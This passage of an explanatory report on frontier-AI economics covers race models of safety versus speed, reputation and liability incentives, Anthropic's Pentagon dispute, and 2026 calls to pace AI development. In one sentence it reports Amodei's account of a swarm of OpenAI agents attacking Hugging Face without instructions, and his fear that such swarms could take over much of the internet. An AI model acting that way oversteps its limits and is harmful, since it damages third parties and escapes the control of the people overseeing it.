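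Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors call the number of firms at which this switch happens the critical market size. Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm until the market grows past that size, when the value becomes negative and firms race anyway. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, Dziuda explains that firms "may as well participate" because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they were in the market. According to the article, this could explain why some AI leaders warn of disaster while investing billions in the technology. The model does not test this explanation against others.

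In the model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the industry is below the critical size, but more dangerous if it is above. This may be because firms that stand to gain from AGI spend part of a bigger budget protecting that gain, while firms that expect AGI to hurt them whoever builds it have little to protect and mainly want to avoid losing the race. If the model is right, restricting chips could reduce safety in an industry with two or three labs and increase it in a crowded one.

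### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result by looking at the last step of the race, when a finished system is ready to deploy. Tan writes mostly about the United States and China, but the algebra works for two companies as well. If the follower gets no share of the market, the payoffs are:

$$\text{leader: } \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I \qquad \text{follower: } -(1-\pi)D$$

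In Tan's model, an AI system is safe with probability $\pi$ and is then worth $V$. Deploying it costs $I$, and a disaster causes each side a loss of $D$. A firm faces the same expected loss from disaster, $(1-\pi)D$, whether it leads or follows, so this loss doesn't affect its choice between the two. The firm deploys as soon as $V$ is greater than $I/\pi$. To make a profit on average, counting its own loss from disaster, it would need $V$ to be greater than $(I + (1-\pi)D)/\pi$. Between these two values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", the firm deploys even though it expects a loss on average.

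Suppose the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, deployment costs $40 billion, and a disaster would cost each firm $1 trillion. A firm will deploy once the market is worth more than $50 billion, although it should expect a loss until the market is worth $300 billion. If the disaster would cost $2 trillion, the break-even value rises to $550 billion but the firm still deploys at $50 billion, so there is a wider range of market values at which firms deploy at an expected loss.

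Concern about safety can even add to the pressure to deploy first. If a firm believes that its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent, then going first lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 10 percentage points, which reduces the expected loss by $100 billion. That is more than the $40 billion cost of deployment, so the firm would want to go first even if the system earned nothing. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

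But the cancellation depends on the strong assumption that when one firm holds back, its rival immediately deploys an equally risky system. If the rival would spend another year on safety, holding back would lower the chance of disaster, and $D$ would affect the decision again. Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose whether to cooperate before the race starts. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the loss from a disaster is larger than the advantage of moving first.

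### Does a bigger prize mean less safety?

One might expect firms to take bigger risks for a trillion dollars than for a billion. In several of these models they do not. Let a firm's chances of winning safely, losing safely and suffering a disaster be $p_W$, $p_F$ and $p_Z$. Its expected payoff is

$$p_W W + p_F F + p_Z Z$$

If all three payoffs become ten times as large, so does the expected payoff of every possible safety level, and the level that was best before is still best. The larger gain from hurrying is offset by the larger loss if the firm destroys itself. If a disaster leaves the firm with nothing, $Z$ is zero and stays zero when multiplied by ten, so only $W$ and $F$ need to grow tenfold for the best level to stay the same.

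The table applies the two-firm formula to six cases, again with $\mu = 1$ and neither firm knowing its capability. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Winner earns | Loser earns | After a disaster | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 0.80 | 37.5% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 0.80 | 37.5% |
| 200 | 20 | 0 | 0.90 | 44% |
| 200 | 120 | 0 | 0.40 | 0% |
| 100 | 20 | −100 | 0.40 | 0% |
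| 1,000 | 200 | −100 | 0.73 | 31% |

The first two rows show the scaling argument. In the third row only the winner's earnings have doubled, and the risk goes up. In the fourth, each firm also has a business that will bring in another $100 billion whoever wins the race, as long as there is no disaster. The prize is still $80 billion, as in the first row, but the firms have so much more to lose that they take full precautions. (The zeros should not be taken literally. They come from a simple formula in which a firm can buy perfect safety.)

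The last two rows are an exception to the scaling argument, probably an important one. In these rows, a disaster also costs each firm $100 billion in damages, which is enough to stop the race when the winner earns $100 billion. When the market is ten times as large and the damages are the same, the chance of disaster goes back up to 31 percent. A penalty fixed in dollars, like any other loss that does not grow with profits, deters less as the industry grows.

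The same rows show why it matters who bears the harm. A firm that causes $100 billion of damage to outsiders is in the first row if it pays for none of it and in the fifth if it has to pay for all of it.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, show that the scaling argument still holds in a race that unfolds over time. Each of two firms advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's, and the further the leading technology advances, the more likely a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm weighs the percentage by which a little more progress would raise its profit against the chance that this progress causes the disaster. Because the gain is a percentage, the size of the market does not affect the firm's decision.

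In one of their examples, the firms split a pot of money according to how advanced each one's technology is. With one set of parameters, competition can push the technology as far as a level of about 3.5, while a firm whose rival never got started would stop at about 1.9. The upper limit rises to about 4.7 if market shares respond twice as strongly to a technical lead, and falls to about 1.0 if the firms always split the pot equally. The size of the pot doesn't affect any of these results. In another example, where the firms use the technology to cut their production costs, a larger market makes them stop earlier because a given cost saving adds a smaller percentage to profit when profit is already high.

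The argument does not hold when firms pay for safety and speed with money, because a tenfold larger prize does not make chips ten times more expensive. Jensen and colleagues model firms that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. They set the prize to 1, so the price of compute in their model is measured relative to the prize. Doubling the size of both the prize and the disaster therefore has the same effect as halving the price of compute, which leads firms to buy more of it.

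Whether the extra compute makes things safer depends on how quickly safety gets harder as AI becomes more capable. Suppose, as in one of Jensen and colleagues' examples, that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute a firm spends on them. If a 1 percent gain in performance reduces safety by 2 percent, doubling both compute budgets multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by about 0.7. If it reduces safety by only 0.5 percent, doubling them multiplies those odds by about 1.2. A bigger prize therefore makes the race more dangerous in the first case and safer in the second. Jensen and colleagues checked this pattern by solving the model for many sets of values but did not prove it. Nobody has good measurements of which case describes frontier AI.

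Greater commercial value strengthens the case for safety measures with a fixed cost. In the earlier example, doubling both the lab's revenue and its possible loss from a disaster made the testing budget easier to justify, but not the 30-day delay.

Profit can also affect safety by drawing in more companies. A market worth $1 trillion can support more labs than one worth $10 billion, and investors will give each of them more to spend. Even if a larger prize doesn't change any one firm's choices, adding firms can raise the risk. Going from two firms to five doubled the risk in Armstrong's model, and in Bueno de Mesquita's it might push the industry past the critical size. This seems a better argument for the view that profit erodes safety than the claim that large sums make managers reckless. It is still incomplete, because the rising cost of training a frontier model keeps many companies out.

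Three things matter more than the total at stake: the gap between winning and losing, the share of the harm that the firm escapes, and whether safety measures delay the firm or cost it money. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also counts a firm's impatience as a factor, along with the externality and the contest for the prize.

### What happens when the assumptions change

Most of these models give the winner a large advantage. If the loser in the two-firm example earned $60 billion instead of $20 billion, enmity would be 0.4 and both firms would take full precautions. In Tan's example, giving the follower a quarter of the market doubles the value at which firms deploy, from $50 billion to $100 billion. With an equal split, neither firm has any reason to go first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can make firms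 deploy too early, but that firms may also wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experience.

The AI market of 2026 does not look winner-take-all, since the lead changed hands within months. That counts against the most alarming versions of these models, but it does not make the race safe. Labs that are almost level resemble the leader in Armstrong's model with a lead of 0.1. Where customers switch easily, a small technical lead has a large effect on market share, which is the condition that pushes firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model furthest toward cutting safety. A lab can therefore lose heavily by being three months late, even in a market with several lasting winners.

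A lab that is far ahead can be more careful. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a large enough compute subsidy to one firm brings the chance of disaster close to zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can use the subsidised compute for safety. Smaller subsidies can backfire. Helping a firm that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often lowers overall safety, partly because the rivals cut safety to keep up.

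Another assumption in the models is that safety slows a firm down. If each precaution in the two-firm example slowed a firm half as much, the equilibrium would again be full safety. Jensen and colleagues allow for cases in which safety does not reduce performance, and give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. Some of labs' safety work is similar. Customers want an agent that follows instructions reliably, and research that makes it do so may also make it less dangerous. But few customers will pay more because a lab has tested whether its model could help someone build a weapon. The view that competition erodes safety is therefore more convincing for dangers that buyers do not notice.

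The model also assumes that a disaster ruins everyone. If it instead ruined only the firm that caused it, and the rival then took over the whole market and earned $100 billion, the chance of disaster in the two-firm example would fall from 37.5 to about 17 percent. It would fall because a careful firm could profit from a careless one's failure. A security breach at one lab might fit this case. A catastrophe that brought down the economy, or led governments to shut down the industry, would be closer to the original model.

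When firms can watch each other and react, a shared disaster can have the opposite effect. In Armstrong's model, teams choose once and cannot respond to a rival's choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances steadily in the background, and a disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of what that research can handle. Each firm can race or pace itself, advancing only as fast as safety research does.

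The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. In one of their examples, safety advances half as fast as a racing firm can. If the risk of disaster, measured as a rate per unit of time, is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a permanent agreement to pace themselves. Above 1.0, they can sustain pacing but not permanent racing. Between 0.5 and 1.0, they can sustain either. At a risk of 0.9, two firms that start level each earn about 16 percent more if both pace themselves than if both race. But if a leader slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival keeps racing regardless, the leader earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced too. Both firms would therefore prefer to pace themselves, but each will do so only if it expects the other to respond in kind.

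Fudenberg and Koh's result contradicts Tan's conclusion that the prospect of a worse disaster deters no firm. In Tan's model, a firm that holds back cannot change what its rival does, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's it can lead the rival to hold back too, because both firms want to survive.

The two models also differ on how information about rivals affects safety. Armstrong's teams are safest when they know nothing about each other, because they use what they learn only to judge how much safety they need to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms need to see each other's progress to tell whether a rival has kept to the slower pace. If a lab can hide a new AI model until release, it can race in secret and build a lead before anyone reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, firms then keep to the slower pace only if the delay between building an AI model and revealing it is short enough.

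## The view that profit gives firms reasons to pay for safety

The race models treat safety mainly as something that slows a firm down. But a lab that sells to the same customers year after year has reasons to pay for some safety even if no law requires it. Customers may leave after an accident or pay extra to avoid one, and people the lab harms may sue it. The lab's owners would also be exposed to any disaster it caused. In each case, higher expected profit could raise spending on safety. The figures in the examples are again invented unless noted.

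### Reputation

Before buying access to a model, customers can rarely check how carefully the lab tested it. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when a seller in this position would keep a promise of high quality if no court could enforce it and the managers did not value honesty for its own sake.

An honest seller pays for quality every year and earns a steady profit. A cheat charges the same price for a cheaper product, makes extra money once, and then loses its customers for good, because Klein and Leffler assume that every buyer hears about it. Their condition for honesty simplifies to

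$$\frac{Q}{r} > G$$

where $Q$ is the yearly profit from honest sales, $r$ is the interest rate the firm uses to discount future money, and $G$ is the one-time gain from cheating. $Q/r$ is what it is worth today to receive $Q$ every year from now on.

Suppose a lab earns $2 billion a year, discounts at 10 percent, and could save $5 billion once by cutting the safety work behind its product, but would then lose its future profit. That profit is worth $20 billion, so the lab keeps doing the safety work. If competition pushes its profit down to $400 million a year, its future profit is worth only $4 billion, and cutting the safety work becomes more profitable. Competition can have the same effect without reducing this year's profit, by making that profit less likely to last.

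| Yearly profit | Chance each year of losing it all to a rival | Value of future profit | Does the $5 billion saving pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 0% | $20 billion | No |
| $2 billion | 30% | $3.5 billion | Yes |
| $400 million | 0% | $4 billion | Yes |

In the textbook case of perfect competition, the price just covers the cost of good quality, so a seller has no future profit to protect and always cheats. Buyers expect this and pay only for the quality they can check, so nobody sells the better product even though some people would pay for it. Klein and Leffler conclude that customers have to pay a premium above the competitive price to get good quality, because the seller would lose that premium by cheating. A price war between labs would therefore weaken their reason to maintain quality that buyers can't check if it used up the premium.

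Competition can leave a firm with some incentive to pay for safety, because $Q$ includes the return on money that the firm cannot get back by closing down. A lab that has spent billions training a model needs customers to recover that money, even if it earns only a normal return. But a frontier model loses its lead within months, so this stake shrinks quickly unless the lab keeps investing.

The incentive also depends on customers finding out that a firm has cheated. If the chance of that were only one in five, the lab with $20 billion of future profit would expect to lose $4 billion by cheating and gain $5 billion, so it would cheat. Klein and Leffler point out that the premium needed to keep a firm honest is higher when customers forget past cheating, or when new customers have not heard about it. If buyers cannot tell which firm was at fault, the whole industry loses sales. A serious accident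 might make businesses wary of AI in general, and the lab responsible would then bear only part of the loss.

The high valuations of frontier labs partly support this argument. An accident that cut Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation by a tenth would cost its owners $150 billion. Testing that made such an accident one percentage point less likely would be worth $1.5 billion to them, three times the testing budget in the first section's example. The one-tenth figure is a guess, but even a fall of one-thirtieth would be enough to justify that budget.

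### Customers who pay for accidents

Customers can also reward safety before anything goes wrong if an accident would cost them money. Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models one AI provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the cost instead of the provider.

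The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each agency then negotiates a fee, adds training of its own, and competes for travellers. An agency's cost of serving a customer, before the fee, is

$$a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

Here $a$ is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and $b$ is the extra cost of accidents at the starting level of training. $k$ is the agency's own safety data, and $n$ is the provider's. The exponent $\rho$ is below 1 because general data suits an agency's needs less well than the agency's own data, and $\beta$ measures how fast accidents fall as data grows. The examples below set $\beta$ to 1, so doubling the total data halves the cost of accidents.

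An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take travellers from its rivals. Because part of its gain comes at its rivals' expense, the agencies spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profit. By the formulas, when five agencies sell fairly similar trips (0.5 on a 0-to-1 similarity scale), a small cut in one agency's accident costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that agency as to the industry.

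But rivals also reduce each agency's sales, and therefore how much it gains from safety. If similarity stays the same, going from two agencies to ten lowers the level of safety each would choose for itself by a third. Competition therefore makes the agencies spend more than a cartel would, but less than they would with fewer rivals. If the market is ten times as large, each agency wants about 3.2 times as much safety training, because the same training protects more sales.

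The provider's incentive is weaker in one respect. Its training helps every agency, but it collects only part of the benefit through fees. Suppose extra training would cost $10 million and save ten agencies $2 million each. If bargaining leaves the provider with 40 percent of that $20 million benefit, it gets $8 million, which is less than the training costs, so it does not do the training. The agencies would gain by paying for it together, but each negotiates alone. Tsoy also finds that a provider invests less when it charges by the token, as labs usually do for API access, than when it charges a flat subscription.

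According to Tsoy, adding providers would lower fees but not safety, as long as switching between them is difficult. If customers could switch freely, providers would undercut each other until none earned anything from its customers. This resembles Klein and Leffler's result that firms invest in quality only if competition leaves them some profit.

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as bad advice and explicitly excludes catastrophes. It assumes that safety training never makes an AI model less useful and that businesses know what accidents cost them. These assumptions seem reasonable for a chatbot that misquotes a refund policy, but they fit badly with a filter that blocks questions about viruses, because the filter protects people who aren't customers and annoys some customers.

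### What happened when Anthropic refused a customer

Good measurements of what buyers will pay for a safer model are hard to find. The clearest commercial test so far is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) over limits on how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude. Because the dispute was about limits on use, it provides little evidence of how buyers value testing or security.

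Anthropic describes itself as the first frontier lab to put models on the government's classified networks, and it had worked with the military since June 2024. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a court opinion, gives the history. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

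Within hours of the government's first moves against Anthropic, its competitor OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. By June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). President Trump also said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

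In court filings reported in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 defense revenue were at risk. He said the total could reach "multiple billions of dollars" if other customers read the government's actions broadly. Anthropic was asking the court for help, so it had a reason to stress the damage in these forecasts. A few days earlier, its chief executive had reassured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the government's label covered only Claude's use in work on the department's contracts and left the vast majority of customers unaffected. Both statements could be true if nervous customers left even though the label didn't require them to.

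No figure for the actual loss is public. The dispute did not stop Anthropic's growth. A loss of $500 million would have been about 1.5 percent of its sales in the first nine months of 2026, and a loss of $3 billion about 9 percent. Sales were growing so fast that either loss could be hard to see in the total.

But Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart in the days after the refusal. Axios suggests this is a sign that putting competitive power ahead of safety may not win over consumers. The rise probably shows that some people approved of the refusal, though a week of headlines would lift downloads of almost any app. The extra revenue was probably small. If the publicity brought a million extra downloads and one in twenty led to a $20 monthly subscription, Anthropic would gain $12 million a year. It would need 25 million extra downloads at that rate to replace $300 million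 of defense revenue.

Refusing a powerful customer could improve or damage Anthropic's reputation with businesses, which provide most of its revenue. A bank might trust a supplier more for the refusal, or worry about relying on a company that the government is fighting. Anthropic stresses the second possibility in its share prospectus, or S-1. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports its warnings of lost revenue and business disruption. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that the company also tells investors that customers may delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra contractual protection, however the court cases end.

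The courts have so far disagreed with each other. In August, District Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing it. In September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its restrictions and the unresolved dispute. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions."

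Judge Lin's ruling remained in effect after the appeals court's decision. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit in October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court probably will. Any lab that refuses a government customer loses the contract under Henderson's reading, but if the majority's stands, it may also lose business from that customer's other suppliers, which makes any limit on use more expensive to keep.

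In the best-documented case, the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions and could get a model elsewhere. Anthropic kept its limits anyway, either because it thought they would be profitable in the long run or because it was willing to lose money over them. The Pentagon is an unusual buyer, though, and a hospital might well pay more for a model with stricter limits.

### Liability and insurance

People harmed by a model can sue the lab that built it, even if the lab's customers don't care about that harm. The lab in the first section's example rejected a delay that would have cost $1.2 billion and cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point, because it counted only the $20 billion it would itself lose in a disaster. If courts also made it pay for the $200 billion of harm to outsiders, the delay would reduce its expected losses by $2.2 billion, and it would choose to wait.

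But the lab can pay $220 billion only if it has that much. If the whole company is worth $100 billion, its owners can lose no more than that, since shareholders are not normally liable for a company's debts. The delay is then worth $1 billion to them, and they go ahead without it. Lawyers call someone judgment-proof if they cannot pay what a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell explained that such a firm takes too little care and does too much of the risky activity.

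Commercial success eases the problem by giving owners more to lose. If the lab in the example were worth $500 billion, it would bear the full $220 billion and would accept the delay, provided the delay still cost $1.2 billion. But if the lab is worth five times as much because it sells five times as much, the delay costs $6 billion and the lab would again reject it. Success therefore does much more to make liability effective for fixed-cost measures, such as testing, than for delay.

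Damages also give owners little extra reason to be careful if an accident would ruin the lab anyway, because customers would leave or the government would close it. A court could still award victims whatever is left, but the owners would already expect to lose everything. Criminal liability can still deter managers, because the company's bankruptcy does not protect them from prison. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that people who expect AI to turn out safe, including President Trump, point to both civil and criminal liability. The article also describes pressure in the other direction, from valuations that labs have to justify and from cheaper open-weight rivals.

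Whether the lab or the business using its model is held liable may matter less than expected. In an extension of Tsoy's model, moving part of an existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes neither safety nor anyone's profit, because the provider raises its fees to match. But adding new liability raises safety spending if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly reduces the amount of business, and safety spending may fall with it. This result again covers only everyday errors, where someone can pay for the damage.

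Insurance could in principle extend liability to larger harms. Suppose a lab has a 1 percent chance each year of facing a $10 billion claim. Full cover would cost at least $100 million a year. If passing an outside audit halved both the risk and the premium, the lab would save $50 million a year, whether or not an accident happened. Managers who might ignore the risk of a rare disaster will notice a yearly bill. But this works only if the insurer can tell careful labs from careless ones. Otherwise both pay the same premium, and insured labs have less reason to be careful than uninsured ones.

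The judgment-proof problem also applies to insurance. A lab worth $100 billion has little reason to buy cover for a $200 billion disaster, because half of the payout would go toward debts that its owners could otherwise avoid paying. Enough cover may not exist anyway. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its S-1 that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have the capacity for a catastrophic AI incident. The warning is plausible, but companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, so it does not measure the insurance market's capacity. An insurer whose cover stops at $1 billion also has little reason to care how far losses exceed that amount.

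AI companies' settlements so far have involved much smaller sums and people who could show what had happened to them. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a copyright suit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That was a third of its revenue for the year, but a thousandth of its value at the November 2026 share sale. Authors could look up their titles in the libraries' catalogues. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle lawsuits by families who blamed Character.AI's chatbots for teenagers' suicides and self-harm. The families could point to records of the conversations. Someone whose power fails after a cyberattack would find it much harder to prove that a particular model had helped the attackers.

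### When the developer would share in the disaster

A lab's owners and staff would suffer in a large enough catastrophe even if nobody sued them. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, an essay written with help from Nuño Sempere, works out when this should stop a developer from trading safety for speed. Two developers race, and each divides fixed resources between the two. A developer gets $a$ if it wins with a safe AI, a smaller amount $b$ if its rival does, and nothing if the winner's AI is unsafe. Its expected payoff is

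$$f\,a\,s_1 + (1-f)\,b\,s_2$$

where $f$ is its chance of winning and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the chances that its own AI and its rival's would be safe. Moving resources from safety to speed raises $f$ and lowers $s_1$. The move pays only if

$$\frac{\text{percentage fall in } s_1}{\text{percentage rise in } f} < 1 - \frac{b\,s_2}{a\,s_1}$$

The right-hand side is the share of the developer's expected payoff from winning that it would lose if its rival won instead. When both developers are equally careful, this share is the enmity in Armstrong's race model.

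Suppose two labs each have a 50 percent chance of winning and an 80 percent chance of building a safe AI, and each values a rival's safe AI at 60 percent of its own. The right-hand side is then 0.4. One lab can shift resources to raise its chance of winning to 52 percent, a relative rise of 4 percent. If this lowers its chance of safety to 79 percent, a relative fall of 1.25 percent, the ratio of the fall to the rise is about 0.31, which is below 0.4, so the shift benefits the lab. If safety falls to 78 percent, the ratio is about 0.63, and the lab does better to leave its resources where they are.

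The result also depends on how careful the rival is. If the rival's AI were 95 percent likely to be safe, the limit on the right-hand side would fall to about 0.29, and neither move would be worthwhile. If it were only 40 percent likely to be safe, the limit would rise to 0.7, and both moves would be worthwhile. As in Tan's model, a lab that believes it is more careful than its rivals therefore has a reason to hurry.

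Even when a rival is reckless, copying its methods can be a mistake. Suppose a lab does not mind who wins as long as the AI is safe. It has a 10 percent chance of winning, and its AI would be 90 percent likely to be safe, compared with 45 percent for its rival's. The overall chance of a safe outcome is 49.5 percent. If the lab copies its rival completely, this falls to 45 percent. If its chances of winning and of building a safe AI change linearly as it copies its rival, the best it can do is move three-eighths of the way, which raises the overall chance to about 52 percent. The essay's original answer for this case contained an error, and a reader's correction shows that the lab should speed up only until its chance of winning reaches 25 percent.

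AI Impacts argues that labs' racing does not prove that racing serves their interests, because they may have misjudged the payoffs. Its analogy is that chess champions may be playing chess furiously, but they are not in a chess tournament if all the prizes are for checkers.

Profit strengthens this argument when a lab would also earn money from a rival's success, which raises $b$. For example, Google sells cloud computing to Anthropic, so it gains when Anthropic does well. But when the winner takes nearly everything, profit weakens the argument.

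A reader of the essay raised a more basic objection, that AI development looks more like hundreds of short rounds than a single race. Each round gives money and influence to whoever has the slightly better model, and a lab that loses several may be unable to pay for the next. In any single round, the added danger may seem negligible compared with the lost revenue. The inequality still holds in each round, but fear of the final disaster will rarely determine what a developer does.

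### Harms that profit does not reach

If a coding agent deletes a customer's database, the lab that made the agent has strong commercial reasons to fix it. The customer notices quickly, knows which company to blame, can sue for a sum the lab can easily pay, and may switch to a competitor the next month.

A model might instead give many people a little help with biology, and one of them might release a dangerous virus a year later. Investigators might never learn that the person had used a model, or which lab made it. If they did, the damages could exceed both the lab's value and its insurance, and losing future customers would matter little to a company that was already ruined. The developer would still fear the disaster, but that fear would motivate it much less if it believed that a rival's model would have given the same help. The commercial case for safety is strongest when people can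 see a harm and trace it to a lab that survives to pay for it, so it is weakest for the catastrophes that worry safety researchers most.

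## The view that firms will bear the cost only if rivals must too

Slowing down costs a lab much less if its rivals slow down too. In 2026 the leaders of several frontier labs began to say so publicly. They want a limit or duty that binds every competing lab at once, and they say they would then accept delays they can't afford alone. Critics reply that a slowdown would favor the companies already ahead, or let China take the lead.

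### What the labs have asked for

On July 28, employees of frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures. The signatories expect AI to take over much of AI research and write that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Willison, writing on a software blog, lists Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the prevailing belief among the labs is that none of them can risk slowing down alone.

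Pachocki was more hopeful about labs acting alone. In early September, around the release of GPT-6 Astra, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In a longer extract in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), he says he expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

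Later that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Outside evaluation is a fixed-cost measure, while limits on speed bring delay costs, and Amodei made the limits depend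 on other companies and governments. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

On November 30, Amodei outlined a law with five parts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier overall. The speed limit would make a lab wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law, but Anthropic will start with a voluntary wait of 14 days. Parekh notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) that Anthropic is also delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

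Anthropic's own 14-day wait is therefore about a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days it wants for every company. A company that would bear large delay costs only if its rivals did too would behave this way, but so would one that was still learning how to use the time. Amodei says the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The offer to accept 60 to 90 days is weaker evidence of willingness to bear those costs than the 14-day wait, because Anthropic gives up nothing under the offer until Congress passes a law.

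Amodei thinks that labs respond to more than rules. He describes a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice spreads because others want the same staff and customers. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does this but says that it sometimes doesn't. He also objects that a lab has to race on capability to lead the race to the top, which pushes its rivals to go faster too.

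### The case against a common rule

OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) also names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. It reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

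*Anthropic Armageddon*, an earlier opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, sets out the capture argument in more detail. It compares Anthropic to a maker of patented drugs that designs an approval process too expensive for makers of cheap copies. It also criticizes Amodei's proposal that the government be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, treating it as a restriction on open-source AI.

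The size of this problem depends on the rule. Requiring every developer to spend $50 million a year on audits would take less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's current annual revenue but would bankrupt a start-up with sales of $20 million. A waiting period for only the few companies at the frontier would not affect the start-up. A power to block models could shut out open-weight developers, who cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Support from Altman and Musk does little to rebut the charge, since every large lab gains if newcomers stay out.

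Karpf accepts that commercial incentives push labs toward recklessness but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself, least of all under a plan from Anthropic, the company in the lead. A rule that delays every lab equally leaves them in the same order and keeps the leader ahead for longer, so Anthropic has a selfish reason to want one. Such a rule could still reduce the risk for everyone, and a government could write it without letting Anthropic choose the terms.

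The US government has so far preferred speed. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and Republicans in Congress have largely followed. Democrats take control of both houses in January and want a bill, but Trump could still veto it.

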